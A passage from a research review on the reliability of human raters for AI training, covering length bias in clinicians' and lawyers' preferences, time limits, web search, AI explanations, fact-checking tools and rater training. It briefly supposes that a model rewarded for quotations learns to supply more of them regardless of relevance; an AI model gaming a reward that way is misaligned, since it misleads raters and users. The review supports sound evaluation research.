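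The same people scored the answers and chose between them, so the results show that the form of a question can keep what a rater knows out of the data. Suppose a cardiologist sees two readings of a heart tracing, both dangerously wrong, and scores each −2 for accuracy. Asked which is better, she picks the one that at least recommends a repeat test. Her choice is recorded as a win for that reading, even though she scored both as failures. A developer could learn that both were wrong by asking her to judge each answer separately, without hiring anyone more knowledgeable.

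To partly correct model rankings, Elhassan and colleagues propose first reversing any preference where the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. This would change at most about 6 percent of the choices in the comparisons with complete scores. It would not correct the cardiologist's two bad readings, because she scored them the same.

### How much of the preference is surface

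The claim that clinicians fall for style rests mainly on a statistical comparison. Elhassan and colleagues predicted which answer a clinician would choose from three separate sets of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{model}}}{\ell_0}$$

where ℓ_model is the log-likelihood of the observed choices under the fitted model and ℓ₀ is their log-likelihood under a model with no features. A value of 0 means the features do not help, and a value of 1 would mean that they predict every choice with certainty.

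Accuracy and harmlessness scores alone gave a fit of 0.551, and a set of features labeled "surface" gave 0.588. Signs that an answer refused or escalated the case had a fit near zero. Elhassan and colleagues divided each figure by the sum of all three, and attribute 51.6 percent of the explained preference to surface features and 48.3 percent to safety (the accuracy and harmlessness scores).

The label "surface" is misleading, however, because the set includes clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. An incomplete medical answer may fail to mention that chest pain needs urgent care, so completeness is often part of safety. The two sets also overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate figures. Adding the other features to the safety scores improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the other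 features improves it by about 0.14, so clinicians evidently cared about both. Elhassan and colleagues do not report a separate figure for length in this comparison, so the share of preference that length alone explains is unknown.

Preferred answers tended to be longer, and long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50 versus 24 percent). But difficult cases may lead models both to write more and to make more mistakes. Elhassan and colleagues repeated the statistical comparison within specialties and found that the "surface" share was even larger in surgery and urology. They say this confirms that expertise does not weaken the appeal of fluent answers, but their data cannot establish that because no laypeople rated the same answers. Style might still influence clinicians much less than it influences laypeople.

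### Why a preferred model can still fail often

Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models. GPT-OSS 120B, the most preferred of the 12 models listed, failed on harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred, failed in 7.2 percent. This is a useful warning to anyone who chooses a medical model by preference ranking, but the wider pattern is less clear than the paper suggests.

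The text states that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. But in the listed results, every average for harmlessness is positive, and the only negative average for accuracy belongs to Qwen-VL Max, which ranked ninth in preference. A chart shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. The listed scores give a correlation of about −0.06, so preference was almost unrelated to a model's failure rate.

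Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the models were tested on different cases, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Specialties chose models relevant to their own work, and only some models could read images. Clinicians marked 89.9 percent of answers on electrocardiograms as failing on accuracy or harmlessness, so a model that often reads electrocardiograms will fail often. Clinicians could still sensibly prefer it in most comparisons if the other models' answers were even worse, because a preference only compares models on the same case.

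The individual comparisons avoid this problem because the same clinician judges both answers to the same case. They are the better evidence about raters, and in them experts mostly choose the answer they consider safer.

### Lawyers and longer documents

Isolating the effect of length requires varying it, as Yang and colleagues did in their study of legal work. They recruited 51 practicing lawyers, most with eight or more years of experience, for 30 tasks typical of large commercial firms, such as outlining a reply brief or summarizing a credit agreement. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either compared three documents in pairs or scored each one on a rubric written by legal experts.

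The lawyers' preferences matched the intended order of quality in 66.9 percent of comparisons. Rubric scores matched it in 54.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Giving a preference was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

In 99.3 percent of the compared pairs, however, the document meant to be better was also longer, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent document in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document 70.3 percent of the time when it was longer, and they preferred it 43.7 percent of the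 time when it was shorter.

To estimate how much length had mattered, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = (0.703 − 0.437)/2, or 13.3 percentage points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0 points. Length was therefore associated with about 66 percent of the original 20.3-point advantage over guessing. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the plausible range is about 44 to 94 percent.

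Yang and colleagues do not call all of this bias, since a model told to write far more may add useful analysis along with padding. How much the documents differed in length also seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the intended document 64.0 percent of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7 percent when they were furthest apart. The small change fits a habit of favoring whichever document is longer, but the lawyers may have had good reasons for doing so.

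### Experience and time spent

Lawyers with more years of practice matched the intended order less often.

| Group | Preferences matching the intended order | Rubric scores matching it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or less | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4 to 7 years | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8 to 11 years | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12 to 15 years | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16 to 19 years | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 years or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |
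| Less time than the median | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| Median time or more | 70.8% | 54.4% |

This result could mean that experience makes lawyers either worse or better judges. The intended order was nearly identical to the order of length, so a senior lawyer who was unimpressed by length would be less likely to reach the "right" answer. Senior lawyers may also have had firmer views about what makes a good memo, which might not match the qualities listed in a prompt. Breaking down the length reversal by experience would help to separate these explanations, but Yang and colleagues do not do this. The most and least experienced groups were also small, with seven and three lawyers respectively.

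Slower judgments matched the intended order somewhat more often. But nobody assigned the lawyers to work quickly or slowly, so the difference may be due to the kind of lawyer who takes longer or the kind of task that needs more time.

### Preferences or scores

Elhassan and colleagues recommend scores because preferences miss safety problems, whereas Yang and colleagues found that preferences recovered quality better than rubric scores did. The two findings are compatible because the studies measure success differently. Elhassan and colleagues treat the clinicians' scores as the standard and test whether preferences agree with them. Yang and colleagues test how well the lawyers' preferences and scores each recover the quality level named in the prompt. Neither standard is an independent check of which claims are true, so a memo the model wrote under the "excellent" prompt could still misstate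 the law.

The scoring tasks also differed. In MOOVE, clinicians give a broad verdict on qualities such as harmlessness, while the legal rubrics split a task into as many as 26 items and award points for each. In about three quarters of the item-by-item comparisons, documents of different intended quality earned the same points. For example, if a rubric awards a point for mentioning a filing deadline, a good memo and an excellent one will both earn it. Yang and colleagues also note that the supplied rubrics may not have captured the differences the prompts created.

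Part of the advantage of preferences over rubric scores may also come from length. Under the researchers' model, preferences would have matched the intended order only 57.0 percent of the time if the two documents had been equally long, close to the 54.2 percent for rubric scores. The comparison is rough, because the 57.0 percent comes from 12 lawyers and a subset of pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Still, it weakens the case for replacing rubrics with preferences to stop training from rewarding length.

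Developers can ask raters both to mark errors and to give a preference. For example, a lawyer could mark any false statements in each document and also say which document is better overall, in line with Coyne's proposal for separate judgments. The preference would capture qualities that are hard to list, such as judgment or persuasive force.

### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about the same kind of answer. In the medical comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, physicians were more consistent with one another than laypeople were, but still not very consistent. The reliability of a single rater was about 0.16 for physicians and 0.09 for laypeople, on a scale where 1 means that the ratings are perfectly consistent. These figures are converted from the reliability of the averaged ratings, which was 0.49 for five physicians and 0.50 for ten laypeople.

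A lawyer's preference matched the majority view of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time, and two lawyers chosen at random agreed 55.3 percent of the time. These figures probably understate agreement, because the lawyers usually read different versions of the documents. On MOOVE, clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, which is a problem because factual accuracy is a main reason for hiring experts.

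Some of this disagreement is reasonable. Elhassan and colleagues mention that clinicians can differ over how much risk is acceptable or what to assume when a question is vague. A treatment that is standard in one country may also be unavailable in another. Averaging such judgments would produce a compromise that no clinician holds, so it would be better to record where each clinician works and which guideline they had in mind.

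If experts differ because of random slips, combining their judgments helps. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' preferences on each task, the order of the three quality levels had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, even though individual preferences matched it only two thirds of the time. But excellent documents were on average the longest and intermediate ones the shortest in all 30 tasks. The pooled order would match the intended order just as well if the lawyers had shared only a mild preference for longer documents.

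Pooling expert judgments is also expensive. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at $48,500 for 3,069 judgments, or about $16 each, although much of the work was unpaid. Three expert opinions on every comparison would cost far more than an ordinary human preference, which Lambert prices at a dollar or more. Developers with a limited budget may get more from sending experts only the answers whose errors laypeople are likely to miss.

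### Experts outside their field

A well-qualified rater can still know little about a particular question. The five physicians in the study by Afolabi and colleagues worked in fields that included general practice, dermatology, radiology and anesthetics. All of them rated the same 30 questions from a general medical forum, including one about unusual gynecological symptoms. A radiologist knows far more about such a question than most laypeople but may not know the current treatment. Afolabi and colleagues say the physicians agreed so little because many of the criteria were subjective, and gaps in the physicians' knowledge could be another reason.

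Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. Some tasks were never skipped, but lawyers declined 22.2 percent of assignments to assess a summary of a credit agreement for a securities filing and 18.9 percent of those on the treatment of employee shares in a merger. Without that option, the dataset would have contained more judgments labeled as expert from people who considered themselves unqualified to make them.

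A lawyer in that position still has to choose something, and length and organization are the easiest things to compare. Style is likely to matter more in such judgments, but the evidence for this is missing. Yang and colleagues report results by years of practice, time spent and type of task, but not by whether a task matched the lawyer's specialty. Their lawyers did state their practice areas, so a later analysis could make at least a rough comparison. Developers could collect the same information for every rating and let raters answer "I can't judge this."

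## Experiments on rating time and fact-checking tools

A lawyer might find a mistake in a memo outside her field if she had an extra half hour and a search engine. Developers can give their current raters more time and search tools, but neither helps much if a rater doesn't know enough to interpret what she finds.

In most experiments on time and fact-checking tools, people answer a question or check a claim rather than choose between two AI answers. These experiments show which errors raters can catch, but a rater who catches an error may still prefer the answer that contains it.

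### Time to read the whole text

Time makes a large difference when people have to find the evidence in a long document. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, most several thousand words long. The question writers read each text in full and mostly asked about motives, causes and descriptions, which a reader can't find by searching for a name.

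Crowdworkers answered the questions either timed or untimed. Timed readers saw the question and its four options, then had 45 seconds to look through the text and choose. Untimed readers read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it, which took about 50 to 60 minutes. Timed readers were right 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Untimed readers matched the accepted answer 91.2 percent of the time, but their own votes had helped to set that answer. Pang and colleagues therefore also had three people who had not worked on the text before answer each of 367 questions. The majority answer was right on 93.5 percent of these questions.

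The gap arises partly because Pang and colleagues paid writers a bonus for each question that most timed readers missed and most untimed readers answered correctly. The dataset therefore contains more such questions than ordinary rating work would. The gap still shows how little readers can learn from a quick look. Combining the answers of several timed readers did not make up for the lost time either, since at least three of the five were right on only 50.1 percent of the questions.

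Reading everything also takes less time than it sounds. The reader goes through the text only once, so an hour for 20 questions works out to three minutes each. Developers could save time the same way by giving one rater many answers about the same document, although any misreading would then affect all of that rater's judgments.

Adding a minute affected accuracy much less than removing the time limit did. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used similar texts of about 5,000 words, with two options per question. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds, accuracy hardly changed and was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, 194 workers had 90 seconds. Most submitted an answer before the time ran out, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

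These results are consistent if extra time helps mainly when it lets people change their method. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read, so a worker with two minutes still has to skim. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three to ten minutes, and whether that is enough depends on how much there is to read and check.

### Time without expertise

More time is a weaker remedy when a question requires specialist knowledge. GPQA, a benchmark by David Rein and colleagues, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that the answers would be hard to find with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the human results. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted access to the web, and got 34 percent right, compared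 with 25 percent for guessing. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting problems that they identified afterwards.

In *QuALITY*, the text contains everything the reader needs, and understanding it takes only ordinary reading skill. In GPQA, a non-expert may find the right page and still not know which formula applies or whether two findings are compatible. A developer could find out whether its raters lack time or knowledge by giving a few of them unlimited time to redo a sample of items with known answers. If they hardly improve, they probably lack knowledge.

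GPQA probably understates what non-experts can do with a search engine in ordinary rating work, because its question writers set out to exclude questions that a rater could look up in a minute, such as the usual dose of a common painkiller. The gap between experts and non-experts would look even larger on GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of 198 questions, because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts missed. Experts got at least a quarter of the full set wrong, so even the right specialist is not a perfect standard on problems this hard.

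### Fast ratings and long sessions

None of these studies randomly assigned time limits to people choosing between AI answers. Yang and colleagues found that slower lawyers matched the intended order somewhat more often, but the lawyers set their own pace. A direct test would randomly assign raters 2, 10 or 30 minutes for the same pairs of answers, some containing known errors, and compare how often each group preferred the wrong answer.

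In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 participants each rated 20 pairs of AI answers, either as text or as speech. Text pairs took an average of 79 seconds. Raters sped up as they went along, and the reported rate implies that the last text pair took roughly 40 percent less time than the first. Average ratings stayed stable, so Broukhim and colleagues interpret the speedup as greater efficiency rather than declining effort.

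That interpretation is plausible but hard to confirm without knowing which answers were correct. A rater who stops checking facts halfway through can keep giving the same average score. The session also included only about 26 minutes of text rating, so it is weak evidence about people who rate answers all day.

Raters preferred longer answers in both formats, but the preference was stronger for text. Listeners had to hear each answer in full before rating it, and their trials took 136 seconds on average. Hearing the full answers may have weakened the preference for length, but text also lets raters see at a glance which answer is longer. Developers could separate these explanations by showing text one sentence at a time.

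Raters sometimes choose quickly because one answer is clearly better, so a fast rating is not necessarily careless. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to learn how strong a preference is. The method sorts choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the choice was faster. It compares choices only within similar groups, such as those made by one rater, because people work at different speeds and some tasks are more complex. In experiments with simulated choices and response times, it matched standard Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

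With real response times, this method could reinforce errors. If a confident tone leads raters to choose a wrong answer quickly, the reward model will treat their choice as a strong preference and score that answer especially high. Discarding fast ratings would remove many easy, correct judgments along with the careless ones. A better check is to include some wrong answers that look right and see whether a rater's fast choices on them are correct.

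Fatigue and stress could also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose this as a hypothesis and outline how to test it, but present no data. They start from the fact that a reward model learns from ratings given in many different states of mind. If π_s is the share of ratings given in state s, and P_s is the probability of preferring answer A in that state, the model learns the average

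$$\bar{P}(A \succ B) = \sum_s \pi_s \, P_s(A \succ B)$$

Suppose rested raters prefer a correct answer A over a confident wrong answer B 70 percent of the time, and tired raters 40 percent of the time. If half the ratings come from tired raters, A wins 55 percent of the time and the reward model still scores it higher. If four fifths of the ratings come from tired raters, A wins only 46 percent of the time and the reward model scores B higher.

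Records of working conditions would help to test this idea, but they are scarce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the RLHF datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but usually lack time on task, breaks and workload. Outside researchers therefore usually cannot tell from a dataset what time limit a commercial rater had or how far into a shift the rater made a given choice. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotation workers concerns content moderation and safety labeling rather than preference rating.

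### Web search

A search engine is the simplest tool to give a rater, but searching can make a false claim more believable. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on this with people in the United States. In the first, 3,006 people judged whether recent news articles were true, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before deciding. The researchers compared these judgments with the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers who judged the same articles.

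Encouraging people to search online raised the share of false or misleading articles they rated as true by 5.7 percentage points. Aslett and colleagues describe this as a 19 percent increase, which implies that the share rose from about 30 to 36 percent. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false switched to calling it true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it switched to calling it false.

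The researchers repeated the second experiment with the same articles three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had a chance to respond, and searching still raised belief in the false articles by 6.6 points. In a fourth experiment, on articles about COVID-19, the increase was 6.7 points.

Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and by 15 points in the fifth, where belief in false articles rose by 10.7 points. In these two experiments, people became more willing to believe whatever they were checking and at most modestly better at telling true from false. In the other three, where people judged the same article twice, belief in true articles rose by only 2 to 5 points, less than belief in false ones did.

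In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results, and the researchers rated the news sites using NewsGuard, a service that scores outlets for reliability. Of the people who searched for information about false articles, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15 percent of those who searched about true articles. Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results contained a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not control which results people saw, so differences between the people could explain part of this pattern.

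Aslett and colleagues attribute the poor results largely to data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages and more unreliable ones. People often reached them by copying the article's own words into their searches. Searches for a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine." Searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63 percent of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did.

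How searching affects raters' judgments of AI answers probably depends on where the error came from. If a model invents a court case, a rater who searches for it will probably find no confirmation and so have reason to doubt it. If the model repeats a popular myth about a medicine, a search may return dozens of pages with the same myth. Raters who paste the model's sentence into a search engine are especially likely to find pages worded the same way. Developers could tell raters to search for the underlying question instead, such as what the maximum dose of a medicine is, and to check who published the answer.

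Recent viral news is a difficult test for search, and the participants were not paid raters with instructions on judging sources, so the experiments don't show that raters do worse with a search engine on typical questions. But developers can't assume that giving raters a search engine lowers the false approval rate, and they should measure results for true and false answers separately.

### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

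Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the sources themselves. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared passages retrieved from Wikipedia with short explanations from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5). The study used 200 claims, half of them true, that crowdworkers had written to mislead people. Eighty participants, 16 per condition, each judged 20 claims with no time limit. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw ten passages, an explanation, or both.

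ChatGPT was given the same passages, and its explanations gave the correct verdict on 78 percent of the claims. People judged 59 percent correctly without help, 73 percent with passages and 74 percent with explanations. Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations as with passages and took less than half the time. The drawback of explanations appears when the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

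| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not reported |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The columns for participants who saw no explanation cover the same two groups of claims. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. This is over-reliance, which means following an aid when it is mistaken. Participants said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, and that they themselves knew too little about the topic to disagree. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones.

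Let q be the share of claims on which the explanation is right. If the accuracies in the table stay fixed, explanations beat passages when

$$0.87q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1-q)$$

which holds when q is above about 0.70. Newer models should exceed that easily on claims like these. With q at 0.95, explanations would give an accuracy of about 84 percent and passages about 78 percent.

A developer worried about reinforcing errors should still hesitate to show raters explanations, because the remaining mistakes become more systematic. A wrong explanation pushes every rater who reads it the same way. If nine raters independently judged each claim that had a wrong explanation, with the accuracies in the table, their majority would be right about 60 percent of the time with passages but only 17 percent with explanations. Voting with explanations would therefore strengthen the AI's mistakes. The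 danger is greatest when the model in training and the model writing the explanations make the same mistakes, as two versions of one system might.

Showing passages alongside the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. People judged 43 percent of the misleading cases correctly, more than with explanations alone but less than with passages alone. With 16 people per condition, the improvement over explanations alone could be chance. People who saw both and overruled a wrong explanation mostly used the passages. When people saw only the explanation, they most often caught errors by noticing that it contradicted itself, as when ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man died and was buried while giving details that confirmed it. A more capable model would probably make fewer errors of this kind, but people would also have fewer contradictions to help them catch the errors that remained.

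The ten passages contained all the evidence needed to check a claim 81.5 percent of the time, and people were less accurate when some of it was missing. One participant accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, despite finding only a couple of tours in the passages. Claims about a total are hard to check this way because the passages can all be accurate and still leave some items out.

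Si and colleagues also found almost no correlation between time and accuracy (0.10 across all conditions). People spent longer on passages than on explanations, but the passages' advantage on misleading cases came from their content. Giving someone more time with a persuasive explanation may have little effect if nothing on the screen contradicts it.

### Automated fact-checkers

Newer tools search the web themselves and show raters the results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied one at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each labeled for accuracy by high-quality human raters. Their fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence on each claim, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share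 of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of sentences. Crowdworkers without its help were right on 75.1 percent individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right on only 60.5 percent, while the human majority was right on 71.3 percent. Sending those sentences to people and accepting the fact-checker's ratings on the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

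Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and selected evidence worked best. This helped people when the AI would have been right, without hurting them when it would have been wrong. It also raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 percent. The finding agrees with Si and colleagues' comparison and extends it to real AI answers, in cases where the checker performs poorly.

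As raters became more practiced, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and aids that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it long after it has started to make raters less accurate. Repeating the test every few months, with some raters working unassisted, would reveal the change.

Roughly three quarters of the combined system's remaining errors were confident AI mistakes that no human reviewed. The system made about 167 errors in total, and the reported figures imply that about 125 of them were sentences the fact-checker misjudged with high confidence. Some of these are true sentences marked as false, but training could reinforce any false sentences marked as true. Sending a random sample of confident verdicts to human raters would at least help a developer find out what these mistakes have in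 common.

Checking tools can also help AI judges that work without human raters. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges a web search tool for factual claims and a code interpreter for programs and mathematics. To test fact-checking, they generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer in each pair. A simple judge based on GPT-4o picked the better answer 63 percent of the time without the tools and 81 percent with them. A judge using the same model with more elaborate instructions scored 78 percent without the tools and 80 percent with them, so better instructions alone gave most of the improvement.

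Three human annotators without specialist training judged the same pairs. When they chose a winner, they were right 76.8 percent of the time, but they declared a tie in 18 percent of their judgments. Counting each tie as a coin flip would lower their accuracy to about 72 percent. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may affect people more than the AI judge. The human raters did not see the search tool's findings, so the study doesn't show how much the tool would help them.

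The tools often improved AI judgments, but not always, and the results for mathematics were mixed. The fact-checker also relied on the language model to interpret the web pages it found, with no separate check that a page was trustworthy. Unreliable pages could therefore mislead it, much as they misled people in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

### Supplied quotations

A developer can train the model to quote evidence so that raters don't have to look for it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that attached a quotation to each answer. A program checked that the quotation appeared word for word in the source, and human raters judged whether it supported the answer. The developers trained a reward model on those ratings, which also let the system decline to answer when the predicted rating was low. Because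 the program rules out invented quotations, raters can concentrate on judging support, which is harder.

Parrish and colleagues found that quotations also helped hurried readers. People who knew the story had selected up to three short excerpts in favor of each answer. With only the full text and 90 seconds, readers chose correctly between 62.5 and 70.2 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. With the excerpts as well, they were right 72.3 to 74.0 percent of the time. But each additional excerpt made readers 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it came with. Developers who reward quotations may therefore teach a model to supply more of them, whether or not they are relevant.

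A quotation can support an answer that is false. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out rating guidelines that explicitly separate support from truth. Raters first decide whether they can understand a statement, and then whether it would be reasonable to say "According to the source" followed by the statement. If an encyclopedia gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a rater can work out from those dates that he was 25 when it came out. The statement would pass even if the encyclopedia had the wrong date of birth. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment.

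Selective quotation is harder to catch. Suppose a leaflet reads: "Adults may take one tablet every four hours. Do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours." A model tells a user to take one tablet every four hours and quotes the first sentence. The quotation is exact and supports the answer, but someone who follows the advice for 24 hours will take six tablets. A rater who sees only the quotation has no reason to object, while one who opens the leaflet will probably notice the limit. Showing raters the sentences before and after each quotation would be an easy improvement.

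### Errors that checking tools leave

Most of these tools check claims in an answer. They work best on a single date, dose or name, because a rater can compare it with one reliable source. The experiments mainly measured errors in such details, so the last column of the table is inferred from what each tool checks.

| Tool | Errors it can expose | Errors it is likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Facts that reliable pages state differently | Myths that many pages repeat; warnings the rater does not think to look for; conclusions that do not follow |
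| Retrieved passages | Claims that a passage contradicts | Errors whose evidence is missing from the passages; omissions; subtle mistakes in reasoning |
| AI explanation or verdict | False claims that the AI recognizes | False claims that the AI also believes; omissions and bad inferences that it overlooks |
| Sentence-by-sentence evidence | A false statement within one sentence | Missing information; a bad inference from several true sentences |
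| Exact quotation with a support check | Invented quotations; claims the quotation does not support | Selective quotation; mistakes in the source; omissions |
| Running code | Programs that crash or give wrong results on the tests | Failures in situations that no test covers |

A rater can check every fact in an answer and still miss a faulty inference. Suppose a user has had a headache since falling off a bicycle. The model replies that a certain painkiller relieves headaches, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and that the user should therefore take it and go to bed. A search will confirm that the first two statements are true, but the conclusion is dangerous because a headache after a fall can be a sign of bleeding in the skull. Jain and colleagues checked one sentence at a time, partly because reliable labels were easier to collect that way. This method can miss errors that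 depend on how sentences fit together.

Omissions are even harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. The answers about digital abuse that Prakash and colleagues studied often lacked a critical safety warning, yet a fact-checker could approve every line of such an answer. To notice what is missing, a rater has to know what a complete answer would contain. A specialist could list those contents once for each type of question, and less knowledgeable raters could use the list to check many answers.

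## Experiments on training and calibrating raters

A specialist's checklist helps only if raters apply it as the specialist intended. One rater may pass an answer that tells the user to "follow the leaflet," while another insists that it state the daily limit. Developers try to reduce such differences by "calibrating" raters, which can mean teaching them a shared standard, correcting their confidence in their own judgment, warning them about a particular bias, or selecting and paying them by the quality of their work. A rater can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

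### Teaching a shared standard

The best-studied kind of rater training, frame-of-reference training, comes from personnel psychology, where managers and assessors score how well people do their jobs. Experts first divide performance into dimensions and describe good, middling and poor performance on each. They also score some example performances and agree on reference scores. Trainees learn the dimensions, score the same examples, and compare their scores with the reference scores while a trainer explains the differences. They then practice on new examples until their scores come close to the experts'.

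For medical answers, one dimension might be completeness. An answer that gives the dose, the interval and the daily limit would score 5, and one that leaves out the daily limit would score 2. A trainee who gives the incomplete answer a 4 because it is clearly written would learn to score clarity under a different dimension. Such training could weaken the effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected, in which an early good impression raises every score.

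*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed how four kinds of training affect four outcomes, including halo (letting one overall impression influence every score), leniency and rating accuracy. Halo and leniency need to be measured separately from accuracy because a rater can spread out her scores, or lower them all, without bringing any of them closer to the right value. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

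How much training helps is less certain. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) argue in *Rater training* that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to overestimate the benefits of training. Using a stricter control group, they found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. A developer with only a few hours for training should probably not spend them all explaining the rubric.

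Applying these results to AI answers requires some caution. Researchers in this field usually measure accuracy as closeness to experts' reference scores, so the result depends on the experts being right. Raters in these studies can also often see the evidence they need, such as an employee interrupting a customer, whereas someone who doesn't know the correct dose can't tell a wrong dose from a right one by looking at it. Training can teach raters to give a wrong dose a 1, but they still have to find out which doses are wrong. Training should help most with omissions and bad inferences that a checklist describes, which fact-checking tools tend to miss.

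### When raters learn to share a mistake

Trained raters usually agree with each other more, but this doesn't prove that the training worked, because they may have learned the same mistake. Agreement is still a tempting test because developers can measure it without knowing which answers are right.

Suppose three raters judge the same 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Each accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. The developer then trains them on examples whose reference scores favor detailed, unhedged answers. Afterwards, all three accept the same 54 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, and those 12 are the wrong answers that are detailed and unhedged.

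| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two raters | 72% | 100% |
| Each rater's overall accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Each rater's false approval rate | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 82% |
| False approval rate of the majority vote | 22% | 30% |

The majority vote has become less accurate, even though no individual rater has, because the raters' mistakes no longer cancel out. Perfect agreement would have been a good result if the reference scores had been right, but we can't tell whether they were from the agreement figure alone.

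An experiment on RLHF similarly shows that following a taught standard doesn't guarantee useful data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose between short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One group learned to prefer the clip with the higher total score, a rule called partial return. Another learned to prefer the clip whose decisions fell least short of the best possible ones, a rule called regret. The rules can conflict because a vehicle may collect coins while driving away from its destination.

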